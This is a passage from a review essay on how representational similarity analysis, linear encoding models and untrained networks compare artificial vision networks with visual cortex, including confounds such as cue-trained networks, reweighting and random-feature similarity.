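| Marble, stick | 6 | 6 | Smooth ball, rough rod | 6 | 6 |
| Egg, pine cone | 3 | 4 | Rough ball, smooth rod | 6 | 6 |
| Egg, stick | 5 | 5 | Rough ball, rough rod | 6 | 0 |
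| Pine cone, stick | 2 | 1 | Smooth rod, rough rod | 0 | 6 |

For the natural objects, the two systems' dissimilarities correlate at 0.94 without any fitting, although neither system has information about the property the other measures. Reshuffling the labels would not reveal that the systems measure different properties, because none of the 24 possible labellings gives a higher correlation than the correct one. Adding more natural objects would not reveal it either, as long as the long ones are usually rough.

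For the crossed objects, the correlation falls to −0.5, which is negative because, in such a small set, two different objects with the same shape must differ in texture. With a ten-by-ten grid of shapes and textures, it would be −0.02, close to what we would expect from two unrelated systems.

### Networks that see only a pixel

Dujmović and colleagues began with a similar case in two dimensions. In one system, two stimuli are similar if they are close together. In the other, they are similar if they lie in the same direction from the origin. The first dataset has two clusters of 50 points, centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units apart and their directions differ by 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity tables correlate highly. In the second dataset, the centres are at (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are still 9.9 units apart but now lie in the same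 direction, and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the score's dependence on the stimuli a modulation effect.

They then trained copies of VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, some on ordinary photographs and others on photographs with an added cue, a single pixel or a small white patch whose position indicated the category. The copies trained with the cue relied on it completely, classifying images almost perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was absent.

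Some cues were closer together than others. If the cue for cats was near the cue for dogs and far from the cue for ships, a network that tracked only the cue could still represent cats as more similar to dogs than to ships. Dujmović and colleagues compared such networks with three targets, including recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in visual object recognition.

| Target | Images | Basis for the positions of the cues | RSA score of the cue-trained networks with the cue present |
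|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | Small photographs in 10 categories | The target's own distances | Close to the noise ceiling |
| Macaque IT | 3,200 images in 8 categories | The target's own distances | No significant difference from normally trained networks (p = 0.38) |
| Human IT | 910 images in 6 categories, 92 of them for the comparison | The hierarchy of categories | No significant difference from normally trained networks (p = 0.65) |

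Other positions for the cue lowered the scores significantly. In the first two experiments, positions unrelated to the target's distances scored lower than matching ones, and positions with reversed distances scored lower still. In the human experiment, random positions scored lower than hierarchical ones. All the cue-trained networks also scored low when the cue was missing, so how closely a network appeared to resemble monkey cortex could depend on the images used to test it.

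The first two experiments show that a network with entirely different features can match IT as well as a normal network does, but not that this is likely to happen by accident. A search procedure adjusted the cues' positions until the distances between them correlated with the target's distances at more than 0.90, so the experimenters fitted the stimuli even though they fitted no map from the network to the brain. The monkeys also never saw the patches, since the recordings were made while they viewed the original images.

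The human experiment is more worrying for researchers because it did not use brain data to place the cues. The experimenters only put the pixels for animate categories closer to each other than to those for inanimate ones, and did the same for faces and bodies. Many real properties probably follow such a hierarchy. Cats resemble dogs more than ships in shape, colour and texture. A normal network's score on these images may therefore reflect little more than the category hierarchy, which many different features could reproduce.

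Dujmović and colleagues say they did not find such a confound in any existing dataset. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they argue that current datasets probably do contain confounds. Work by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam provides some indirect evidence of a modulation effect in real data. The match they measured between networks and human visual cortex ranged from near the noise ceiling to no correlation, depending on the images.

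A structuralist does not have to care whether a system computes with shape or texture. But a quality space includes every quality a person can experience, and a match on one set of stimuli covers only part of it. If the match disappears with new stimuli, the two systems did not share the whole structure.

### What the choice of distance leaves open

Another argument, from the philosophy of science, is that RSA results can be consistent with more than one mechanism, even when the stimuli are faultless. A network can explain how the brain recognises objects only if it shares the features of brain activity that recognition depends on. Different distance measures pick out different features, and researchers rarely test which of these features matter for the task.

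The activity patterns (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) rise and fall together, so their correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between them, is 0. Their Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is about 17. A researcher who uses correlation distance therefore assumes that the overall level of activity carries no information, while one who uses Euclidean distance assumes that it does.

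The choice of dissimilarity measure can change a scientific conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues showed people faces at five angles and recorded activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron responds most strongly to a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The data fitted both hypotheses when the analysis used Euclidean distances, but favoured the single-view hypothesis when it used correlation distances.

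RSA can still be used to study mechanisms, because the choice of distance can be tested. A good measure should rate two networks as similar when they make similar errors on unusual images, such as silhouettes. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses the same general criterion, that differences in behaviour should go with differences in internal similarity. Passing such a test would still be correlational evidence. To find out whether later brain areas use the overall level of activity, an experimenter would have to change that level and observe the effect on recognition. Testing Paßler and Doerig's requirement that later stages exploit a neural structure requires the same kind of evidence.

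### Generalising to new stimuli

Defenders of RSA have improved its distance measures and statistics. Noise makes ordinary distances too large, since even two responses to the same stimulus differ a little. Cross-validated distances avoid this bias by multiplying differences from independent repetitions, so the noise cancels on average.

In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues (2023) address generalisation to new people and new stimuli. They use the bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing people and stimuli from the data with replacement, to estimate how much a result would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

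Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that predicted brain distances equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with small samples of those stimuli. Tests that allowed for variation only among people falsely showed one model to be better in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people, although the intended error rate was 5%. Adding people made the problem worse, because it gave a more precise measurement of a difference that arose by chance from the choice of stimuli. Tests that also allowed for variation among stimuli kept the error rate below 5%.

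In another simulation, Schütt and colleagues generated artificial brain data from one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and tried to identify the layer. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3% of cases. But the right layer was always among the candidates. In the example with the marble and the stick, a researcher who tested a shape model and a colour model against the texture system would probably find that the shape model fits better. The bootstrap would confirm this, because each redrawn sample would come from the same world, in which long things tend to be rough.

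Schütt and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to the population from which the experimenter sampled the stimuli. They note that even very different representations tend to have positively correlated dissimilarity matrices, because almost any system represents physically similar stimuli as similar. They therefore regard a score above zero as weak evidence, and recommend comparing each model with rival models and with the noise ceiling. This is good advice, but the networks that relied on a pixel would do well in both comparisons, since one matched the normal networks on monkey data and another came close to the ceiling.

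Controlled stimuli address the confound itself. When the features were shape and texture, four objects were enough to separate the two systems. But every additional two-valued feature doubles the number of stimuli in a fully crossed design, so ten features require 1,024. Some designs need fewer stimuli, but the experimenter still has to know which features to cross. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is possible for natural photographs, which have an enormous number of features and feature combinations. They also recommend "controversial stimuli", images chosen because two models make different predictions about them. These don't require a list of features, but they can only distinguish between models that someone has already proposed.

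The defence is therefore strongest where researchers can name the competing explanations and separate them. They can do this for colour by using hues around yellow to tell perceived hue from cone signals. For a network with thousands of learned features and a few hundred photographs, nobody can yet list the competing explanations.

### Features that dominate the distances

Even with perfectly crossed stimuli, a dissimilarity matrix gives more weight to some features than to others. Suppose one system has one shape neuron and one texture neuron, and a second has one shape neuron and nine identical texture neurons. Both contain the same information about the four balls and rods. But texture counts nine times as much as shape in the second system's squared distances, so the two systems' dissimilarities have a correlation of only 0.59.

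*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this sensitivity to duplicated features and offers a partial remedy. Activity that is irrelevant to the task can dominate the raw distances, so that networks with the same function appear to have quite different similarity structures. Removing that activity restores agreement between the similarity structures of the activity that remains. However, researchers first have to separate relevant from irrelevant activity, which is much harder in a brain than in a model.

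As in Kornblith and colleagues' example, networks that compute the same function can also have different dissimilarities. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, add that a constraint on a linear network can determine its similarity matrix, but that two different constraints give two different matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, find that symmetries among the stimuli allow many equivalent codes with different matrices, and that a network's matrix can drift as training continues. A low RSA score therefore does not prove that two systems work differently.

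Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, review experiments on features that matter equally to a network's task but are represented very unequally in its activity. The networks received 32 binary inputs and learned two classifications at once: an easy one, reporting the value of a single input, and a hard one, reporting whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks classified new inputs perfectly on both.

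In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. This imbalance also affects RSA. The average squared distance between two randomly drawn activity patterns is twice the total variance, so a feature with half the variance contributes half the average squared distance. The easy feature therefore counts about ten times as much as the hard one in RSA, although the network needs both.

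As a result, networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy task, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. When the experimenters used several easy or several hard tasks, the networks trained on hard tasks resembled the easy-task networks more than they resembled each other.

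Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training networks on the hard task first narrowed the gap. The second is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways that have different similarity structures, whereas the natural ways of representing a simple feature differ only by a linear transformation.

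If brains have similar biases, a match between a network and a visual area may come mostly from simple features that almost any visual system would learn. The bias could also hide important structure. For example, the colour rings in V1's minor components would have hardly any effect on a dissimilarity matrix for the whole of V1. A structuralist who identifies experiences by neural distances therefore has to say which activity counts towards the distance, and variance alone is a poor basis for choosing it.

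Giving every component equal weight would not solve the problem, because many components are noise. In the two-task networks, all but two dimensions of the last layer are irrelevant to behaviour. Interventions can show that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose their targets with the same variance-based methods, so they may confirm the role of a prominent feature and never test a weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the system can do. In their networks, this would quickly show that the analysis had missed something, because the easy feature cannot explain how a network determines whether four inputs add up to an odd number.

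## Linear encoding models of visual cortex

RSA leaves the relative weights of a network's features unchanged. A linear encoding model fits separate feature weights for each brain measurement, so a feature that barely affects the network's distances between stimuli can still contribute a lot to the prediction. Neuroscientists have used these models to score hundreds of artificial networks on how well they predict responses in visual cortex, and many very different networks get almost the same score.

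### Near-equal scores for 224 models

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 computer-vision models with human visual cortex. They ran about 50,300 representational similarity analyses and more than 1.8 billion regressions. There were so many regressions because an encoding analysis fits a separate one for every voxel.

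McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, fit a ridge regression from one layer of a trained network to each voxel, which is the usual procedure. Their data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI recordings in which four people each saw the same 1,000 images three times.

Researchers can also combine such regressions with RSA. Voxel-encoding RSA builds a dissimilarity matrix from the voxel patterns that the regressions predict for held-out images, then correlates it with the matrix built from the measured patterns. Unweighted RSA instead uses the distances between the layer's own activation patterns.

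Conwell and colleagues found that architecture made little difference when they held other factors constant. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, predicted brain responses about as well as transformers, in which every patch of the image can influence every other. Models that learned from images alone did about as well as models that learned to match images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

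An earlier survey by the same group, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell et al., 2021), reached a similar conclusion about architecture. It tested 72 networks on 16 regions of the human visual system. Reweighting the features improved the predictions substantially, and the weights worked equally well on thousands of new images, so overfitting does not explain the high scores.

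The 2024 study also found that many models scored similarly high even though their representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard methods for linking models to brain activity "may be too flexible". Even language models such as BERT, which learn only from text, can predict brain responses to images. *Monkey See, Model Knew*, by Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, examines this result in people and monkeys.

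The method's flexibility is limited, however, since the training images made a difference. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) gives another example. After ridge regression, a model made of 14 hand-specified image computations matched AlexNet in early visual cortex, but it scored 0.317 to AlexNet's 0.391 in ventral visual cortex, which includes the areas that support object recognition.

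### How reweighting removes differences

Suppose a brain area has two voxels. One responds at +1 to rods and −1 to balls, and the other at +1 to rough objects and −1 to smooth ones. Networks A and B both have these two features, but the shape feature is three times as strong in A and the texture feature is three times as strong in B. For the four balls and rods of the previous section, the squared distances are:

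| Pairs that differ in | Brain | Network A | Network B | Either network after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 4 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Texture only | 4 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 40 | 40 | 8 |

There are two pairs of each kind. Before fitting, each network's distances correlate with the brain's at 0.59, but the two networks' distances correlate with each other at −0.32. The regression for the shape voxel gives the shape feature a weight of 1/3 in A and 1 in B, and the regression for the texture voxel gives the texture feature a weight of 1 in A and 1/3 in B. After fitting, both networks predict both voxels perfectly. Their predicted patterns have exactly the brain's distances, so each network's distances correlate at 1 with the brain's and with the other network's.

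With thousands of features, the regressions can hide differences between A and B in two further ways. If A also has features for colour, B has features for size and the voxels respond to neither, the regressions give these features weights near zero, so they barely affect the score. If B has no shape feature, it may still have hundreds of features that correlate with shape in photographs, as roughness did with length in the pine cone and the stick. A weighted sum of these features can approximate shape, even on held-out photographs with the same correlations.

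Simulations can show how fitting affects model selection, because the experimenter knows which model produced the data. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares the true model with a rival that had some different features. In one condition, unweighted RSA gave the true model a correlation of 0.367 and the rival 0.333, while voxel-encoding RSA gave them 0.616 and 0.585. Fitting raised both scores by about 0.25 but left the gap between them at about 0.03. With noisier data, unweighted RSA picked the right model 75.0% of the time and voxel-encoding RSA 72.2%. The higher scores after fitting therefore did not mean that the test was better at identifying the right model.

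Real recordings can show a similar pattern. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), two untrained networks' scores on one person's V1 voxels differed by 0.047 under RSA but only 0.002 under ridge regression. RSA also scored an untrained network 0.028 higher than a trained one, while ridge regression scored the trained one 0.029 higher. The study tested four possible sources of this disagreement and found support for none, so reweighting is a plausible but unestablished cause.

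The penalty in ridge regression restrains the fitting. A feature that varies a hundredth as much as another needs a weight a hundred times as large to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large. Ridge regression therefore still relies more on features that vary a lot, and it keeps some of RSA's sensitivity to proportions. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) place encoding analysis and RSA in a single mathematical framework.

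### Nine networks before and after fitting

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of training and fitting separately. They compared nine image-recognition networks, from 8 to 201 layers deep, with fMRI responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and places.

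Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to its 100 strongest components and made one dissimilarity matrix per component. They then looked for the non-negative weights with which these matrices best added up to the brain's matrix, and repeated the procedure to combine the layers. This gives the analyst less freedom than voxel-wise regression, because it can strengthen or weaken components but cannot mix them. Each test used 12 images and five people that had played no part in the fitting. The averages over the nine networks, as shares of the explainable variance, were:

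| | Random weights | Trained on object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Features in their original proportions | 12% | About 20% |
| Features reweighted to fit the brain | 21% | 48% |

All four figures include a fitted combination of layers. The last is more modest than it sounds, since it corresponds to a squared correlation of 0.08 against a noise ceiling of 0.16.

The random networks serve as a null model because they had the same number of adjustable weights as the trained ones. Flexibility alone therefore accounts for about 21%, and the rest of the 48% depends on features the networks learned in training. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on object recognition gives networks many of the right features, but not in the right proportions.

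Reweighting the features also made the networks harder to tell apart. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed in score by more than the natural variation among people, and afterwards none did. Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training (r = 0.49), but this correlation fell to 0.07 when the features were reweighted.

Storrs and colleagues infer that the deep hierarchy of local filters the networks share matters more than their differences. That may be right, but the example of networks A and B shows that reweighting could produce the same convergence among networks that arrange images quite differently. A set of 62 images is also small, and the choice of images can change the result. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, one kind of network accounted for 94% of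 the explainable variance in the front part of object-selective cortex on one image set, but only 32% on another.

### Known networks in place of the brain

Equal scores could mean that the networks are equally good models of the brain, or that the test can't distinguish between them. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) investigated this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew.

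Han and colleagues began with recordings from monkeys, using Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. Networks with very different designs scored nearly the same, with standard deviations of about 0.02 in V2, V4 and IT. The researchers then took six networks as candidates and used each in turn as the target. In nearly every case, the candidate with the correct architecture had started training from different random weights than the target. The analysis used 3,200 images and 3,000 of the target's units, with no measurement noise, so conditions were much better than in any experiment on a brain.

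Ridge regression ranked the correct architecture first for most layers, but it ranked a wrong one first for several layers of three targets. One of these targets was ResNet18, which passes information only forwards. For some of its layers, ridge regression ranked CORnet-S first, a recurrent network that feeds activity back into earlier processing. A neuroscientist who trusted this ranking would wrongly conclude that the target had feedback loops.

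Centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA with no fitted weights, ranked the correct architecture first every time, though sometimes only narrowly. Han and colleagues also tested whether kernel alignment and regression could tell convolutional targets from transformers, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers but leaving out the target's exact architecture. Across three targets, regression failed to separate the two families significantly in 10 layers, and kernel alignment failed in 15. Comparing models without fitted weights therefore does not guarantee a correct identification either.

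More natural images made the right architecture easier to identify, as did measuring all of the target's units, at least for kernel alignment. But the scores themselves may have little room to improve, because AlexNet predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. Since nobody thinks the brain is an AlexNet, individual units in an artificial network may be harder to predict than the neurons in these recordings. If so, a raw score is weak evidence of how close a model is to the brain.

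### Dimensionality as an explanation

If architecture matters so little, something else must separate good predictors from bad ones. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, propose that it is the number of dimensions a network actually uses. A layer with thousands of units may vary along only a few directions. If λᵢ is the variance of the i-th principal component, the effective dimensionality is

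$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

Three components with equal variance give a value of 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, the value is 100/66, or about 1.5.

Elmoznino and Bonner measured the dimensionality of 568 layers, mostly from one family of convolutional networks, and used each layer to predict recordings from macaque IT. Layers with higher dimensionality predicted held-out responses better. This relationship held among untrained networks, among trained networks, and among networks compared at the same layer, where the number of units is identical. Results were similar for human object-selective cortex but not for monkey V1.

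Elmoznino and Bonner explain this partly by probability. A network with a single dimension can predict a neuron only if that dimension is the right one, while a network with hundreds has a much better chance that some weighted sum of them will work. In their simulations, high-dimensional networks should usually predict better even if the brain's code is low-dimensional. This is awkward for a structuralist, because a network could then score highly through the variety of its dimensions, without arranging stimuli as the brain does. But fitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the same relationship appeared in RSA with no fitted weights.

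One objection is that, in the preprint of Conwell and colleagues' study, dimensionality was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones but was not associated with score among the trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture can change the variances for reasons unrelated to learning, so dimensionality can be meaningfully compared only among similar architectures. They also averaged each feature over its positions in the image before measuring dimensionality, while the preprint's measure mixed variation among features with variation across positions.

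Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, make a more basic objection. They show that the expected error of ridge regression has the form

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i .$$

Here Wᵢ is the share of the brain's variance that lies along the network's i-th component, and Eᵢ is the fraction of that share left unpredicted. Eᵢ depends on the network's variances and the number of training images, and it is smaller for components with more variance. Dimensionality depends only on the variances, so one cannot tell from it whether the components match the brain.

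For example, regression on a network with two components might leave 10% of the first and 60% of the second unpredicted. If 80% of the brain's variance lies along the first component and 20% along the second, the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. If the shares are reversed, the error is 0.50, even though the dimensionality is the same.

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 stages of 32 networks and found no strong link between dimensionality and error when they used the full activity. When they averaged over positions, a fairly strong link appeared in IT, as Elmoznino and Bonner had reported, but the predictions generally got worse. They also combined the variances of an untrained network with the alignment values Wᵢ of a trained one, and vice versa. For IT, the trained network's alignment values produced nearly all of the improvement, whichever variances they used. Training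 therefore seems to help mainly by aligning a network's components with brain responses, and dimensionality is at best part of the explanation.

Properties other than dimensionality may also explain how well a model predicts neural responses. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, models that kept factors such as pose and lighting in separate dimensions generally made better predictions.

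### Small changes to the images

A less worrying possibility is that the networks score equally because the regression picks out structure they share and discards the rest. According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, different vision networks converge on a common structure, which matches human visual cortex better than the parts specific to each model. If this explanation is right, networks with equal scores should make similar predictions even for slightly altered images.

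McNeal and Ratan Murty tested this with 14 standard networks that predicted responses in areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes about equally well. For each image, they searched for the small change that would most alter a model's predicted response. They kept the changes below the level that people could detect in a pilot experiment.

Such changes greatly shifted the predictions of standard models, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. The arithmetic of weighted sums helps explain why. Suppose 10,000 features each have a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and each shifts by 0.01. If every shift raises the prediction, the total change is 10. If the directions are random, most shifts cancel and the total change is typically about 0.1.

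A change that disrupted one standard model usually had little effect on the others, and the image directions to which different models were most sensitive had almost nothing in common. This counts against the idea that regression leaves only what the models share. The fitted models evidently kept their own sensitivities, which ordinary held-out photographs had not revealed.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested networks trained to resist such changes. Changing their predictions took larger alterations, which affected other models more often and looked meaningful to people. For example, the search lowered the face area's predicted response by making an image look less like a face. This difference is largely absent from encoding scores. Canatar and colleagues had found that training for resistance improved predictions of V1 from early layers but made little difference in V2, V4 and IT.

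Sensitivity clearly separates models better than predictive accuracy does, but this isn't evidence that it measures likeness to the brain, because the number of layers would also separate them better. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that a brain area barely responds to changes a person can't see, and they made no new brain recordings to check this. To test the assumption, an experimenter would have to show people the altered images in a scanner and compare their responses with the models' predictions.

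### What a downstream neuron could read

Defenders of linear encoding models can argue that the freedom to reweight features is realistic. To a first approximation, a neuron multiplies each input by the strength of a synapse, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. The next stage can therefore compute a weighted sum of an area's activity in a single step. Majaj and colleagues, who recorded the IT data that Canatar and colleagues used, reported in 2015 that learned weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predicted how well people recognise objects.

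On this view, the difference between networks A and B hardly matters. A neuron that receives input from A can have a weak synapse for shape and a strong one for texture, and it will respond identically to a neuron that receives input from B with the strengths reversed. Reweighting also corrects the bias that Lampinen and colleagues found in unweighted RSA, where a feature essential to the task can have almost no influence on the distances. High dimensionality also benefits this kind of readout. When Elmoznino and Bonner trained a simple classifier on 50 new object categories, it was more accurate with high-dimensional networks.

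Storrs and colleagues suggest reweighting a model's features when asking how complex a brain area's features are, but not when asking whether visual experience explains how common each feature is.

However, this defence justifies treating two populations as equivalent if each is a linear function of the other, while the usual analysis only predicts the brain from the network. A network could have a million features that the brain lacks and still predict the brain just as well. Predicting the network from the brain would reveal those features. Unlike a neuron, a regression can also use every unit in a layer, and the network activity it reads contains no noise. Researchers can use comparisons between animals to choose stricter maps.

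The main difficulty for structuralism about sensory qualities is that linear maps preserve what a downstream neuron could read but can change which stimuli are most similar, as in the four-colour example. A high encoding score is good evidence that a network contains much of the information in a brain area. To get from that information to a quality space, a structuralist would have to find out which weighted sums the brain actually computes, because those weights determine how much each feature counts towards similarity.

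## Untrained networks that predict visual cortex

An untrained network can resemble visual cortex. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, measured how training changed AlexNet's similarity to IT and concluded that architecture contributes more than learned weights. To interpret such results, we need to know how much similarity structure a random network has and where that structure comes from.

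### Why random weights preserve similarities

Suppose a layer has m units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels in an image. The weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. If d is the vector of pixel differences between two images, each unit's responses to them differ by a random amount with mean 0 and variance |d|²/m. The squared distance between the two activity patterns is the sum of the squares of these m differences, so on average it equals |d|², the squared distance between the images. If the weights follow a bell curve, the typical error is a fraction √(2/m) of the true value, or about 4.5% with 1,000 units and 1.4% with 10,000.

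The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, proved in 1984, extends this to all pairs of images at once. About 3,950 random units are enough to keep every squared distance among 100 images within 10% of its original value, with high probability. The required number of units grows with the logarithm of the number of images and doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so about 7,900 units are enough for 10,000 images.

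Most networks also rectify their units, so a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. This changes the distances but not their order. Scale two inputs to the same length and let θ be the angle between them. Only the part of a unit's weights that lies in the plane of the two inputs affects its responses, and this part is equally likely to point in any direction φ. The two responses are proportional to cos φ and cos(φ − θ), and both are above zero only over an arc of π − θ. The average product of the responses, divided by its value for identical inputs, is

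$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\phi\,\cos(\phi-\theta)\,d\phi=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

This normalised similarity is 1 at 0°, about 0.61 at 60°, 0.32 at 90°, 0.11 at 120° and 0 at 180°. Its slope is −(π − θ) sin θ / π, which is negative between 0° and 180°, so inputs separated by a larger angle always end up less similar. Adding more random layers narrows the range of similarities but keeps their order. For two inputs at right angles, the similarity is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

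Many researchers compare dissimilarity matrices by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. A wide enough random layer preserves that order when the input vectors have equal length, so it gets the same RSA score as the input itself.

Colour shows how this can produce a human-like structure. An image file stores each colour as an amount of red, green and blue, so pure red is (1, 0, 0) and yellow is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the average of each colour's three values removes brightness and leaves red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta at the corners of a regular hexagon, with 60° between neighbours. A wide random layer gives neighbouring colours a similarity of 0.61, colours two steps apart 0.11 and opposite colours 0. These similarities place the colours in the right order around a circle, without any training or fitted map. Engineers chose the three primaries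 to suit the three cone types of the human eye, and the random layer passes on the resulting geometry.

The same formula explains what an encoding model gains from random features. Ridge regression depends on a network only through the overlaps between its activity patterns, and in a very wide random layer these overlaps follow the formula. As the layer widens further, the predictions converge to a fixed rule that assigns similar responses to images with similar pixels, so the extra width doesn't give the regression unlimited freedom. This rule will predict a brain area's responses to held-out images whenever the area also responds similarly to images with similar pixels.

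### What convolution adds

Pixel similarity is a poor guide to how alike two photographs look. For example, three images on a black background might show a short bar on the left, the same bar on the right, and a few scattered dots that overlap neither bar. No two of these images share a lit pixel, so the pixel vectors of every pair are at 90°. A random layer that connects every unit to every pixel gives each pair a similarity of 0.32, so in this layer the two bars are no more alike than a bar and the dots.

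A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, and pooling then keeps only the average or the strongest response within a region. If the region covers the whole image, the two bars produce identical responses even when the filters are random, while the dots usually produce different ones. Even with random weights, the network contains some information about the world, because its design is based on the assumption that a pattern keeps its significance when it moves.

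In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) compared dozens of wide, randomly initialised networks with brain recordings from monkeys and humans, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. They used linear regression to map each network's features onto the recordings, so only the regression weights were fitted to data. Convolutional networks predicted the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained models when pooling compressed the spatial dimensions and a large increase in the number of filters expanded the feature dimensions. The same changes improved fully connected networks and transformers much less.

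*Toward a computational neuroscience of visual cortex without deep learning* uses a simpler model, which predicts cortical responses from thousands of random filters by linear regression. On held-out images, its predictions are competitive with those of standard trained convolutional networks for both monkeys and humans.

A network with random weights can still depend on the brain data. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, an evolutionary search selected convolutional architectures for their match to the brain. With random weights, the selected networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers in both regression and RSA. But the search partly replaced training by using brain scores to choose the design, so we can't infer from this result how well an ordinary random network would do.

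### Early visual areas and the effect of contrast

Random filters should do best in visual areas whose responses stay close to the image. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports this pattern for sufficiently complex random-weight convolutional networks. Researchers have also reported that untrained networks predict V1 responses better than trained ones do.

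Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, compared four learning rules in identical convolutional networks, using three people's fMRI responses to 720 images. An untrained network had the advantage at V1 under RSA. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, by the same researcher, retested this result on the original data and a second dataset with eight people, and the advantage largely disappeared. Of 28 RSA analyses of the original data, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive. In the second dataset, with its standard normalisation, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network. Under ridge regression, the trained network did better in all eight people.

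Differences in overall response strength seem to explain the cases where the untrained network led. V1 responds more strongly to images with more contrast, and so does a random rectified layer, because doubling its input doubles every output. Without suitable normalisation, these differences dominated both networks' dissimilarity matrices, especially the untrained network's. In the second dataset, removing the differences changed the untrained network's lead from 0.116 to −0.009.

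### Dimensions that many networks share

If architecture and images alone produced the brain-like part of a trained network, random networks should share it. Chen and Bonner (*Universal dimensions of visual representation*, 2025) measured how well each principal component of a network's activity could be predicted from other networks and from people's brain responses. Because the brain responses are the predictors in the second regression, a network gains no advantage from having a huge number of features.

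One study compared the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 photographs with 20 copies of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, each trained from different random starting weights. Most components of the trained copies were specific to one copy and barely predictable from the brain responses. A small number appeared in every copy, and these were by far the most brain-like. This result also held with one-to-one matching instead of regression. Before training, the copies also had components in common, but these were much less brain-like.

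Components shared by more networks tended to be more brain-like, and the rank correlation was higher in the untrained copies (0.84) than in the trained networks (0.61). Brain similarity rose only a little in the untrained copies, but it rose steadily, and rank correlation measures how consistent a rise is rather than how large.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* covers many more architectures, with 79 distinct ones among its 162 vision models. All but one of the models are trained, and untrained versions of the 79 architectures serve as controls. For each network, the researchers computed the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects and reduced them to 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a score of zero or more. One might give high scores to images of food, and another to images of round things. For every two networks, the researchers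 matched the dimensions one to one and measured how well each pair agreed across images, correcting for the agreement that shuffled images would produce. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other networks.

| | Trained networks | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Universality, scored against the 162 models | 0.196 | 0.047 |
| Universality, scored against other untrained networks | – | 0.223 |
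| Mean correlation with responses in macaque IT | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Correlation across networks between universality and IT score | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy at predicting human odd-one-out choices (chance is 0.333) | 0.438 | 0.352 |
| Correlation across networks between universality and this accuracy | 0.76 | 0.67 |

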